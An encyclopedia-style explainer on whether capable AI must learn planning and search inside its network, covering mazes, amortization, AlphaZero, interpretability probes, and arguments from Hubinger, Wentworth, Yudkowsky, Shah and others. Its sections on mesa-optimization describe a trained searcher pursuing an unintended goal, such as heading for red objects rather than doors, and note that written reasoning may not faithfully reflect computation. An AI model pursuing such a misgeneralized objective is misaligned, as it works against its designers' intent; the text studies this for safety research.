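# Whether advanced AI capability requires learned planning and search within the model

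## What planning, search and learning are, and where they can sit in an AI system

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means choosing an action by generating possible courses of action and judging their predicted consequences. Search is broader and includes any procedure that looks for an option that scores well on some criterion, such as a route, a chess move or a bridge design. Most of today's strongest AI systems are built around a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training rather than a programmer sets the weights, so researchers have to find out afterwards what procedure the network uses.

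Some researchers expect that a network must plan to handle many kinds of task, so training will eventually build a search procedure inside it. Others think that stored skill can replace planning, or that the planning can happen outside the network, in code that programmers write or in reasoning that the model writes out.

### A maze of 100 cells

A walker has to get from one cell to another in a maze on a square grid with 100 open cells. The walker can step north, south, east or west wherever no wall is in the way. A policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action, and a situation here consists of the walker's cell and the goal cell.

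The simplest policy is a table that lists the next move for each pair of position and goal. There are 100 × 99 = 9,900 pairs in which the walker is not yet at the goal, so the table needs 9,900 entries. Choosing a move takes one look-up. But the table doesn't record where the walls are, so when a wall moves, some entries become wrong and the walker can't tell from the table which ones. It has to learn the table again.

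Breadth-first search stores no moves and needs only the map. It marks every cell one step from the start, then every unmarked cell two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. Tracing the marks back gives a shortest route. Since it never marks a cell twice, a query visits at most 100 cells. If a wall shifts, someone corrects the map and the next query gives a correct route. A new goal requires no change to the procedure, and researchers call a search with this property retargetable. The map is a very simple world model, which is a representation that can be used to predict the consequences of actions (here, which cell a given step leads to).

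A walker could also compare their position with the goal's and take whichever open step brings them closer. This rule is a heuristic, meaning that it gives a good answer without working out the consequences. It takes almost no computation and does well in open mazes. It fails wherever the route first leads away from the goal, because the walker enters a dead end on the goal's side and has no reason to back out. Heuristics can also guide a search. If the search visits the cells nearest the goal first, it will often reach the goal in far fewer than 100 visits.

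Search can also fill the table. Running breadth-first search outwards from each of the 100 cells and recording the moves produces all 9,900 entries in at most 10,000 visits, after which no query needs any search. This is called amortization, which means doing the heavy computation beforehand and storing the result, so that little remains to do at the time of use. Amortization works very well for 100 cells, but much of the disagreement about advanced AI concerns how well it works when there are too many possible situations to list and most of them are new.

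### How a network comes by its policy

A network for the maze would take in the layout, the walker's cell and the goal, all coded as numbers. The numbers pass through a series of layers, each combining the results of earlier ones, and the last layer gives a move. The intermediate results are the network's activations. One run from input to output is a forward pass. It has a fixed number of layers, so the network uses as many for an easy maze as for a hard one.

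Training usually uses gradient descent. A formula called the loss measures how bad the network's outputs are. The training program uses calculus to find which direction to adjust each weight to lower the loss, adjusts them all slightly in those directions, and repeats this many thousands of times. If the designers have examples of correct moves, the loss can measure how far the network's outputs are from them. In reinforcement learning, the designers supply only a reward, such as 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The network tries moves, and training makes the moves that led to reward more likely.

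Neither method determines how the network chooses its moves. A network with a low loss might contain a set of rules of thumb, or something like a compressed table or breadth-first search, and its score on the training mazes may not be enough to tell which.

### Where the question came from

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing computing power beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. He named search and learning as two methods that "seem to scale arbitrarily in this way." His main examples were board games. A program using massive, deep search defeated the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Some 20 years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning by self-play. Sutton wanted designers to build in such general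 methods and leave out their own discoveries. However, people wrote the search in these chess and Go programs, so his history supports the value of search but does not show that a network must learn it through training.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines when training would produce a network that itself runs a search, and argues that varied tasks make this more likely. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. It calls the training process the base optimizer, and a trained network that fits the definition a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer. Other definitions exist, and in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called optimization notoriously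 difficult to define.

### Four places for search

Search takes place during training, when gradient descent looks through possible settings of the weights for one with a low loss. In this sense every trained network is the result of a search, but the network does not necessarily perform one itself. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which does no searching but keeps water in the bottle because a person searched for a shape that would.

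Programmers can also write a search and place it around the network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard example, AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position. In each round, the program walks down the tree, preferring moves with few visits, a high estimated probability and a high average value. When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, it adds the position, evaluates it, and uses the result to update the average values of the moves that led there. After many rounds, it chooses a move based on the visit counts of the moves available from the current position, which are higher for moves the search favours.

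AlphaZero's network supplies the judgement in this process. For a position *s* it gives a list of move probabilities **p** and a value *v*, the expected result of the game. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains, the probabilities control the breadth of the tree and the value its depth: the program need not try every move, and it need not play every line to the end. The network learns from the program's games against itself. If **π** stands for the move probabilities that the search arrived at and *z* for the final result (−1, 0 or 1), training minimises

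(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the predicted value towards the actual result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights θ small. AlphaZero therefore both searches and amortizes. Each round of training stores some of what the search found in the network, which then guides the next search. In the 2017 experiments, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, and lost none of their 100 games. However, programmers wrote the tree search by hand and supplied the rules of the game that it used. In the maze example, the equivalent would be a search program that has the map and uses a trained network to rank the corridors.

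A third place is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. A language model is a network that produces text one small piece at a time, and each new piece becomes part of the input to the next forward pass. Given a maze, the model might write that the north corridor ends in a wall, then return to the last fork and try the east corridor. The text serves as a memory for the search, and a longer text allows more computation than one pass can perform. The model learns this search routine in training but carries it out in words that a person can read.

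Finally, the search can take place in the activations. In a maze-solving network, for example, one layer could mark the cells one step from the start, the next layer could mark the cells two steps away, and a late layer could pick out the first move of the successful route. In a language model, this kind of planning is called latent planning because none of it appears in the text. Some networks also carry activations over from one pass to the next, which gives a search more steps.

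"Within the model" can mean within the activations alone (the narrow reading) or within both the activations and the chain of thought (the wide reading), since the same trained weights produce both. A language model that solves mazes only by writing out its attempts is searching within the model only on the wide reading. AlphaZero's tree search is outside the network on either reading, whatever else the network computes. Much, but not all, of the apparent disagreement about whether capable systems "need internal search" disappears once each side says which reading it means.

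### Why the location matters

A search uses some criterion to choose between options. When training produces the search, nobody has written that criterion down, and it may not be the one the designers intended. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which an agent is rewarded for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward, so training cannot separate them. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate reliably to the red objects.

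A simple heuristic such as "head towards red" would produce the same mistake, so a wrong goal doesn't prove that an agent is searching. Search adds competence in places the agent has never seen. In a new maze, an agent running on a stored table would mostly bump into walls, while an agent that searches can find an efficient route to the wrong object in any maze it can represent. Whether people could notice the wrong goal in time depends partly on where the search sits. They can read the criterion in hand-written code and at least some of the options in a chain of thought, if the text is a fair record of the computation (which is a separate problem). For activations, researchers need special tools.

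### Finding out what a network does inside

The most common of these tools is the probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a network's activations. To look for a map inside a network trained on mazes, a researcher runs the network on many mazes, records the activations at one layer, and trains a probe to predict from them whether, for example, there is a wall east of a certain cell. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers (2023)* applied the method to transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with a separate probe for each layer, cell and direction. With four directions, a grid of 100 cells requires 400 probes per layer. In the network that solved mazes best, the probes could recover the maze's layout from a single list of activations at the second layer.

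This shows that the information is present, but not that the network's moves depend on it. A network that receives the walls as input may pass that information along to later layers that ignore it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm (2020)* describes a test on artificial data in which one property of the input was random noise, irrelevant to the network's task. Probes still read it from the activations well above chance. A powerful probe can also compute the answer itself, so Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommend training a second probe on random labels and measuring how much better the real one does. That guards against an inflated score, but it still doesn't show whether the network uses the information.

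To learn what a network uses, researchers have to change something inside it and observe the effect on its output. The crudest method is ablation, which replaces some activations with zeros or with their average over many inputs. A single set of activations may carry several kinds of information, and ablation removes all of them at once. If ablation makes the maze network walk into walls, the network may have lost information about the map, the goal, or its own position.

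Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an activation with the corresponding one from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum sentence, overwrite one activation with the saved one, and measure how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. The two sentences differ only in the landmark, so any shift indicates where the model handles the landmark. For the maze, one would use two layouts that differ by one wall, where the best first move is north in the first and east in the second. If copying an activation from the first run into the second changes the network's choice from east to north, that activation carries information about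 the wall and the choice depends on it.

The direction of the copying also affects what the test shows. Putting an activation from a successful run into a failing one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting one from a failing run into a successful one tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. A null result is weaker evidence than it looks, because some networks contain backup components that take over when the usual one fails. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. A positive result holds only for the kind of inputs that the researcher compared.

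There is some evidence that the maze networks use their internal representations of the maze, as well as containing them. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks (2024)* reports finding internal features that capture which cells connect and intervening on them, and concludes that they act as a world model. The interventions showed asymmetries, and the paper leaves open whether other networks would show the same ones.

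Showing that the network uses a map does not show that it searches, because it could apply a stored rule of thumb to the map without evaluating more than one route. To establish search, researchers would have to intervene on the network's representations of candidate routes, or its record of how far the search has spread, and show that the chosen move changes to match.

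## The case that general capability needs search learned inside the model

A stored policy works in the situations that training prepared it for. People who expect advanced AI to contain learned search argue that a generally capable system would keep meeting new ones. They argue that when most situations are new, a learned procedure for working out answers performs better than stored answers and takes up less of the network.

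### Generalization and compression

Hubinger and colleagues treat good performance as the result of selection, which they measure in bits. One bit halves the set of remaining options, so picking one plan out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. Training can do this selection in advance by tuning heuristics, or the trained network can do it at run time by comparing actions. In tic-tac-toe, a few simple rules give perfect play, so search adds nothing. Chess has far too many positions for such rules to be enough, and when the paper was written, the best programs for chess, Go and shogi relied on a hand-written tree search. The paper suggests that a plain network could play chess well, within reasonable limits on computing power, only if it learned something like a tree search internally.

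Search has an easier task than a heuristic because it only has to find a good action for the current situation, while a heuristic has to work in every situation the network might encounter. Search can also find a good action immediately in a completely new situation, whereas training can correct a stored policy only afterward.

*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a forum post by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, presents the same argument. One commenter there objected that search generalizes well only if the system can work out which options it has, what each would lead to and how good the result would be. A network that gets any of these wrong in a new setting will choose a bad action.

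The argument from compression is that a search procedure can take less space to store than the answers it finds. Suppose the route through a maze passes 5,000 junctions, with two ways to go at each. Writing down every turn takes 5,000 bits. A programmer can write breadth-first search in about 300 characters, or 2,400 bits, and the same code solves every other maze too. If training favours policies with short descriptions, it might produce a network that can solve all mazes after training on only one. The saving depends on the task having structure. A network that has to learn random labels saves nothing, because no rule for generating them is shorter than the list of labels.

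### Dividing a fixed budget

Hubinger and colleagues turn the generalization argument into a small model. An environment contains *N* situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can supply *P* bits of selection in total, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. It spends *f*(*x*) of them on building a search that contributes *x* bits whenever the network uses it. The rest goes into tuning stored responses, and since the situations have nothing in common, training has to split it *N* ways. Each situation then receives

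(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

bits, and the model assumes that training settles on the *x* that makes this total largest, with *f*(*x*) no greater than *P*. The division by *N* applies only to the stored part, because the network can direct its whole search at whichever situation it is in.

The paper does not specify *f*. As an example, let *P* be 100 and suppose a search of *x* bits takes *x*² bits to build, so that stronger searches take increasingly more bits.

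| Situations (*N*) | Best search (*x*) | Cost of building it | Stored bits per situation | Total per situation | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

With two situations, nearly all the available bits go into stored responses, while with 20 or more, all of them go into search. One more bit of search is worth building as long as it takes fewer than *N* bits to build, because it helps in all *N* situations, while each bit of tuning helps in only one.

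The result is sensitive to *f*. A search procedure may be useless until most of its parts are in place. If any search requires 60 bits in addition to the *x*², training builds no search when there are 15 or fewer situations, and at 16 it jumps to a search of about 6.3 bits. If that fixed requirement were above 100 bits, training could never build a search, however varied the environment.

The argument also depends on the assumption that the situations have nothing in common. Suppose 100 situations fall into five families, and one set of heuristics serves each family. The effective *N* is then 5, and the best split gives each situation 18.75 stored bits and only 2.5 bits of search. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* made this point about GPT-2, an early language model that handled many tasks with a single policy for predicting text. Hubinger and his co-authors acknowledge in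 a footnote that *N* is somewhat vague, because one can divide an environment into situations at several levels.

Another commenter called it "blatantly false" that the resources needed to build a search are independent of the environment. A usable search has to contain knowledge about its domain, or it will redo work that training has already done. For example, some logic puzzles that are very hard in general become easy once the solver knows they have a special form. A co-author of the post replied that the model requires only rough independence, and that environments differ mostly in how much search they require. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the model can't be used to predict how varied an environment must be before search becomes the better option, because nobody has measured *f* for a real network.

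### What favours learned search and what discourages it

Hubinger and colleagues also discuss which features of a task and a training setup should affect whether learned optimizers arise. They give theoretical reasons but no experiments, because they expected learned optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

Varied tasks favour search, for the reasons above, and narrow tasks discourage it. *Risks from Learned Optimization* therefore suggests that many restricted AI services might be safer than one general system. Tasks that involve people may also favour search, because people often act as optimizers. A network that predicts them has to represent optimization, and it might reuse that machinery for its own choices. One of the paper's authors called this argument "pretty speculative" in the forum comments.

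A network can learn to search only if it can represent a search procedure. A table that learns each output separately cannot, so training can never make it an optimizer. A larger network, or one that can perform a wider range of computations, can represent more procedures, including searches. Memory also helps because a search has to store intermediate results, and a network that carries information from one step to the next can continue a search over several steps.

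The biases of the training process also affect whether a model learns to search. A preference for simple solutions favours search, but a penalty on computing time discourages search by favouring models that work things out during training and store the results. Gradient descent changes the network in small steps, each of which usually has to improve performance, so it may never reach even an excellent search procedure if the half-built versions perform badly. A hand-written search around the network, as in AlphaZero, also reduces the benefit of learning another one inside it.

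### A procedure that takes in goals

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has a different argument for expecting learned search. He defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in a problem or goal from a wide class and returns a plan that solves it or scores well on it. The process doesn't have to solve every problem, and the rest of the system handles other parts of problem-solving, such as gathering information and carrying out the plan. This definition is broader than the picture he thinks many sceptics have, in which search produces complete plans and discards the bad ones, a method so wasteful that training would be unlikely to select it.

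His main example is finding a road route from Los Angeles to Seattle. A route-finding program solves smaller problems, such as how to get from Los Angeles to San Francisco, Sacramento or Portland, and builds on the answers instead of listing complete routes. Suppose the trip passes through 10 stages with three towns in each, and roads connect every town to all three in the next stage. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 complete routes but only 87 stretches of road. A program that records the best way to reach each town has to look at each stretch only once.

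The program can save more work by relaxing constraints, which means temporarily ignoring some of them. If it ignores the requirement that cars follow roads, it can easily calculate the straight-line distance from any town to Seattle and use it to guide the search. People do much the same when they plan a grocery trip by first finding a free hour and leaving the choice of store and route for later. Relaxation is a general way of producing heuristics, so a general search doesn't need separate heuristics for every task. Wentworth adds that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance, for example, is useful for most road trips, whatever the destination.

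The argument that training would produce such a process rests on the process's recursive structure. "Get from Los Angeles to Sacramento" is the same kind of problem as "get from Los Angeles to Seattle", so one procedure can solve both if it accepts any start and any destination. With 20 cities, a system that has this retargetable procedure needs only the procedure and a map, instead of a special procedure for each of the 380 ordered pairs. Wentworth expects training to produce the compact version, as long as the network can represent it and the training problems vary enough.

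A search with a fixed goal would already be a compressed policy. Wentworth adds to the earlier case by giving a reason to expect a search that accepts many goals, which is that it has to set its own subgoals. His argument also answers part of the complaint about efficiency, although a search that relies on good heuristics and stored answers to common subproblems is already somewhat closer to what the sceptics describe.

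### General intelligence as a single algorithm

The forum post *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* goes further and claims that general intelligence is itself a search of this kind. On this view, a system either has the algorithm or lacks it. The post compares this to whether a machine is a universal computer, which is also all or nothing. Some surprisingly simple machines are universal computers.

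According to this argument, an agent has to think in abstractions, such as "market" for a mass of traders, because it is part of a world much larger than anything it can hold in memory. It can't know in advance which abstractions it will need, so it must be able to form new ones without limit. A new abstraction is useless if the agent needs long trial and error before it can act on it. The agent therefore needs a planner that can use any concept as soon as it enters the agent's world model. The planner must also accept any objective, because every step of reasoning aims at some result.

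The post illustrates the alternative with a language model that reads "vulpnftj = -1" and correctly completes "3 + vulpnftj =" with 2, though it has almost certainly never seen that word used as a variable. According to the post, training built an arithmetic module with a blank slot for the variable's name. On this account, the language models of the time did everything with such modules, including increasingly abstract tasks, and could fill in the slots but not build new modules. A person, by contrast, could forget tic-tac-toe entirely, read the rules, think for an hour and then easily beat an opponent who moves at random. The post suggests that the person would see at once, from the rules alone, that the centre square is a good move.

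A commenter who disputed the post saw no need for a special algorithm. The commenter argued that ordinary methods had managed tasks once thought to require a general core, such as playing strategic games and using language. Computers had also passed the threshold of universality decades ago, and combining them with planning programs had not produced general intelligence. In the commenter's view, humans pulled ahead of other animals because language and culture let them accumulate knowledge, while the underlying learning methods are probably shared. The post's author answered that planning in most systems can't keep up with new concepts, and that language is useful only to a mind whose planner can keep up. Neither persuaded the other, and the author suggested that only mathematical models and experiments could help at that point.

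The tic-tac-toe example is weaker than it looks. A simple game-playing program also needs only the rules, because there are at most 9! = 362,880 orders in which to fill the board and it can check them all. And a person who has forgotten tic-tac-toe still remembers other games in which the centre matters, so stored skill could explain the quick insight. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* also concedes that a weak general intelligence would be hard to tell apart, from the outside, from a large enough collection of stored skills, so the claim is difficult to test on the systems where a test would be useful. Human limits don't refute the claim, though. The post's reply to someone who asked whether any humans have the property was that nearly all do, but that the brain's limited computing power holds them back.

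Ngo and Yudkowsky had argued over a similar idea on Discord in September 2021. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described many hard problems as searches for an input whose result gets a high score. He thought that solving them draws on common "deep problem-solving patterns", just as a system trained to drive red cars well could also drive blue ones. Humans, he argued, likewise design cars without having evolved a part of the brain for designing them. He saw GPT-3, the leading language model of the previous year, as a mass of memorized shallow patterns, and suspected that adding layers would not be enough to make it a true general intelligence.

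Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied that a system trained mainly to predict might come to understand the world better than humans do while being much less inclined to pursue goals. GPT-3 could already do some reasoning without behaving much like an agent. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts from the observation that AI had solved several of its "grand challenges" with systems far less general than people had expected to need. Yudkowsky conceded that a system might prove one very hard theorem by combining many shallow patterns with a deep search, and in a later exchange with Ngo he accepted that GPT-3's abilities were some evidence for the opposing view.

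Yudkowsky did not accept that training on prediction removes the issue. In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment plans*, a commenter quotes him asking whether a system that solves science problems has "a little goal-oriented mind" inside it, reasoning backwards from the goal of a good prediction. Shah (2022), summarising the 2021 debate, presents Yudkowsky's argument as partly about simplicity. On this account, plans with a very large impact on the world are "consequentialist" because that is the simplest way to get such plans, and so the way people will find first.

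The argument from the form of the problem doesn't show that the trained network itself must search. Finding a path through a maze is a search problem in Yudkowsky's sense, but a look-up table can solve it without searching at the time of use. The search has to happen at some point, but it could happen before then.

### Needed, learned, and aimed at one goal

Arguments for learned search often conflate three claims, each of which can be true without the others: that general capability requires planning, that training will produce planning inside the network, and that the resulting planner will pursue one explicit objective.

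A game from the comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* shows how planning can be necessary without being learnable. The player starts with a random string of text. On each of ten turns, the player adds A or B, and the standard hash function SHA-256 scrambles the result. The player wins if the first bit of the final string is 1. About half of the 1,024 possible sequences win, so a player who can calculate the function will find a winning one after a few tries. A player who relies on rules of thumb seems to have no better than an even chance, and a lookup table would need an entry for every possible starting string. A programmer can write the search in minutes, but gradient descent would probably never find it, because a network that has learned half of the function plays no better than one that has learned none. The commenter who had argued that heuristics are enough conceded the example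 and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but could not define them.

By contrast, the single maze above doesn't require planning, because a list of turns would solve it, but a strong enough preference for short descriptions could still produce a model that searches.

The claim about a single objective is the least secure. Wentworth's procedure takes a new goal with every call, so finding it in a network would not show where the goals come from or whether they are stable and consistent. Humans plan, but a commenter on the forum post pointed out that they don't seem to have a single objective and sometimes appear to change the ones they have. In his interview with Filan, Hubinger called humans mesa-optimizers, though not a central example, and suggested that people may use careful planning mostly to revise their everyday heuristics. The 2019 paper assumes that search gives a system enough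 structure for its objectives to be coherent. It calls this assumption reasonable but says it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that coherence.

### Whether training favours compact procedures

Both the compression argument and Wentworth's assume that training favors compact procedures. The usual justification is that a procedure that depends on fewer weights leaves more weights free to take any value, so more settings of the network implement it. If each weight could take only two values, a procedure that fixes 50 weights would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many settings as one that fixes 60, and a random draw from all the settings that do well in training would be 1,024 times as likely to land on it.

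But gradient descent doesn't draw at random, and its small steps may be unable to reach a compact procedure even if that procedure takes up a lot of parameter space. The 2019 paper cites evidence that neural networks tend to fit simple functions to their training data even when the loss doesn't reward simplicity. This evidence gives limited support for learned search, because a function is only a pairing of inputs with outputs. A complete table of moves and a breadth-first search can compute the same function, so a preference for simple functions can't choose between them. Hubinger likewise told Filan that when two networks behave identically in training, which one training produces depends on the internal structure it happens to favour.

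The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. Breadth-first search is short in an ordinary programming language because the language supplies loops and memory. The program contains the step "mark the neighbours of every marked cell" once and repeats it as often as necessary. A network that passes its input through layers with separate weights has no loop, so it needs a new copy of the step for each repetition. If one copy takes 1,000 weights, a route of 60 steps takes 60,000, while a network that can reapply the same layer needs only 1,000. Wentworth's argument also depends on this, because calling one procedure many times saves space only if the network can reuse the weights that implement it.

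Hubinger and colleagues say that whether compactness favors optimizers depends on how size is measured. They find it more plausible that a solution is an optimizer if it is the program with the shortest source code. For circuits, in which every operation needs its own component, they speculatively conjecture that neither the smallest circuit that solves a problem nor the one with the fewest layers is ever an optimizer. A single forward pass resembles a circuit more than source code. Writing out a chain of thought lets the model loop, since it applies the same weights for every new piece of text. The compactness argument is therefore stronger if "within the model" includes the chain of thought than if it means only a single forward pass.

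They also note a difference from evolution, which many people use as an example of a training process that produced planners. Evolution selects DNA, and a limited amount of DNA has to specify the whole brain, which favors compact brain designs. Gradient descent sets each weight directly, so it has no such bottleneck. In 2021, Hubinger guessed that most systems people were then training did not search internally. His example was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level. It behaved as though it was trying to win, but he thought it probably consisted mostly of heuristics.

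## The case that learned heuristics can take the place of search

On a rival view, capable networks will typically resemble OpenAI Five. Training does the searching and stores the results in the weights, so the finished network has little need to search. The arguments for this view draw on the computation that search requires and on experiments with games, where researchers can switch off a strong program's search and measure how much worse it plays.

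### What a search costs

The argument that training favours search because search procedures are compact does not account for running time. In the 2022 forum post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov points out that very short programs can be extremely slow. His example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order. For ten items that takes 10! = 3,628,800 shuffles on average, while a longer program that inserts each item in its proper place needs at most 45 comparisons. Programmers often accept slow programs because their own time costs more than the computer's.

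Designers fix a network's size and number of layers in advance, and training looks for the weights that give the best approximate answers within those limits. Vendrov imagines a network that can perform at most 50 sequential steps of 100 million operations each, or 5 billion operations in all. If judging one candidate well takes a billion operations, the network can either compare five candidates or use all 5 billion operations to produce one good answer. Search is worth including only if comparing candidates helps more than using the same computation on a single answer.

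Vendrov calls a process search to the extent that it evaluates many candidates before returning the best one. His argument therefore allows for systems that steer towards a goal in other ways, as a thermostat does. He also makes an exception for tasks like randomized mazes, which have few regularities to exploit. Search is at little disadvantage there because no shortcut does better, so a bias towards simplicity in training could favour search.

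Rohin Shah also thinks that search is inefficient compared with heuristics and that training will select strongly for efficiency. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might well consider ten plans, or even a million, and choose the best, but the heuristics that propose those plans would then do most of the selection. Finding one plan among 10¹⁰⁰ takes about 332 bits of selection, and choosing the best of a million supplies only 20, so the heuristics have to supply the other 312.

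Those last few bits can still be valuable. The best of 100 random draws from a bell curve averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a model that can judge its own proposals gains a lot from a few comparisons. Shah's argument is strong against the claim that a network gets most of its competence from search, but weak against the claim that it compares a handful of good options at the end.

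Shah accepted that the efficiency argument doesn't clearly apply to Wentworth's kind of search, which calls itself on subproblems. He still expected systems to be closely tuned to their training domains, with search playing a minor role.

A commenter on Vendrov's post asked what a human-level algorithm that did no search would look like. Vendrov conceded that he had only pointed vaguely towards hierarchical control, in which higher-level controllers set targets for lower-level ones. His best example was AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which he considered superhuman and very unlikely to weigh many possibilities before acting. But AlphaStar plays only one game, and the commenter had asked about human abilities in general.

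### Direct and amortized optimization

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge calls a system a direct optimizer if it works out the best response to each situation when the situation arises. For a situation *s* and a measure of success *U*, it computes

*a* = argmaxₐ *U*(*s*, *a*)

which means the action *a* with the highest *U*. An amortized optimizer instead learns a function *f* from examples of situations *sᵢ* and good answers *aᵢ*. Training finds the weights φ that minimise the total error

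Σᵢ *L*(*f*_φ(*sᵢ*), *aᵢ*)

and from then on the system only has to compute *f*_φ(*s*). *Tutorial on Amortized Optimization* describes the method as suited to solving many similar instances of one problem, because the learned function exploits what the instances share. It can be many orders of magnitude faster than solving each instance separately.

Millidge's distinction matters most when computing power is unlimited. A direct optimizer would then find the best answer, while an amortized one would find only the best prediction of what answers look like in its data. For example, a language model trained on the internet of 2022 and asked for a textbook from 2100 would predict what people in 2022 would write under that title. More training would improve that prediction but bring the model no closer to the real book.

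Millidge expects advanced AI to combine direct and amortized optimization, relying mostly on amortization because it takes much less computation. He thinks people work this way too, acting mostly on habit and planning when a task is new, difficult and worth the effort. A forum reply, *Beren's Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, treats amortization as just one tool for choosing actions that steer towards outcomes. It notes that a planner can consist largely or entirely of learned functions and still behave as a direct optimizer. Millidge leaves open whether amortized training could produce a direct optimizer inside the network, since solving a problem may sometimes be the best way to predict its solution.

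The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, distinguishes two ways of thinking about how an AI system might pursue goals. He has also discussed the extreme case of a system that has a growing stock of fixed routines and never plans. For example, a household robot might have 20 routines and chores that each take five of them in sequence. There are 20⁵ = 3.2 million possible sequences, but the robot doesn't need to store them if the state of the house always indicates what to do next. It washes a pan when the pan is dirty and dries it when it is clean but wet.

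Routines fail when the right step now depends on something later that nothing in view indicates. The robot might cook the last eggs for breakfast although someone needs them for a cake that evening. Its designers can add a routine for eggs, then another for flour, but the number of routines stays manageable only if such exceptions are few or one rule can cover many of them. The value of search is uncertain for the same reason in the model by Hubinger and colleagues, where it depends on how many situations need separate treatment.

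### Game networks without their search

Games give a direct measure of how much skill a network can store. Google DeepMind (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that worked much like AlphaZero, won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten a human champion. Such results are often expressed as Elo ratings, in which a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) gives AlphaGo Zero 5,185 points and the version it beat 3,739. AlphaGo Zero's rating measures the network and its search together, so it does not show how much skill the network itself had stored.

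Chess allows a comparison of play with and without search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to store the results of searches by the chess engine Stockfish in a network. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take about 24 years to compute one at a time. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million weights to predict the estimates. To choose a move, their program runs the network once for each legal move, usually about 30 times, and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

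The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, counting a puzzle only if every move was right. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so memorized positions can't explain the result. Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design.

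| Program | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value estimates only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, move probabilities only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value estimates only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's estimates | 2299 | 95.4% |
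| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

Without search, AlphaZero and Leela were rated 440 to 693 Elo points lower, even though the search ran only 400 rounds per move. By the standard Elo formula, the networks alone would score about 2% to 7% against the same networks with search. But Leela's value estimates without search came within 52 points of AlphaZero with search, so a better network made up for nearly all of the strength that the older one gained from search.

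"Without search" needs some qualification. The transformer's program compares about 30 moves, although it looks only one move deep. It also used Stockfish to help finish won games, because the network has no memory of its previous moves and could keep switching between winning plans. When the network's five best moves all scored above 99%, the program checked them with Stockfish and, if Stockfish's evaluation agreed, played Stockfish's choice among them. Removing the tree search also doesn't rule out some look-ahead inside the network's layers.

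A newer Leela network called BT4 avoids the first of these complications because it chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer (2026)* reports that BT4 plays at grandmaster level this way and won all five games against a person rated above 2100. Five games is a small sample, and 2100 is well below grandmaster strength.

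Learned heuristics can even have an advantage over search in some chess positions. In a fortress, the weaker side has a defence that the opponent can never break. A search may still favour the opponent, who has extra material in every line it examines, because it doesn't look far enough ahead to establish the draw. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a network that evaluated such a position as drawn and found the only move that held it.

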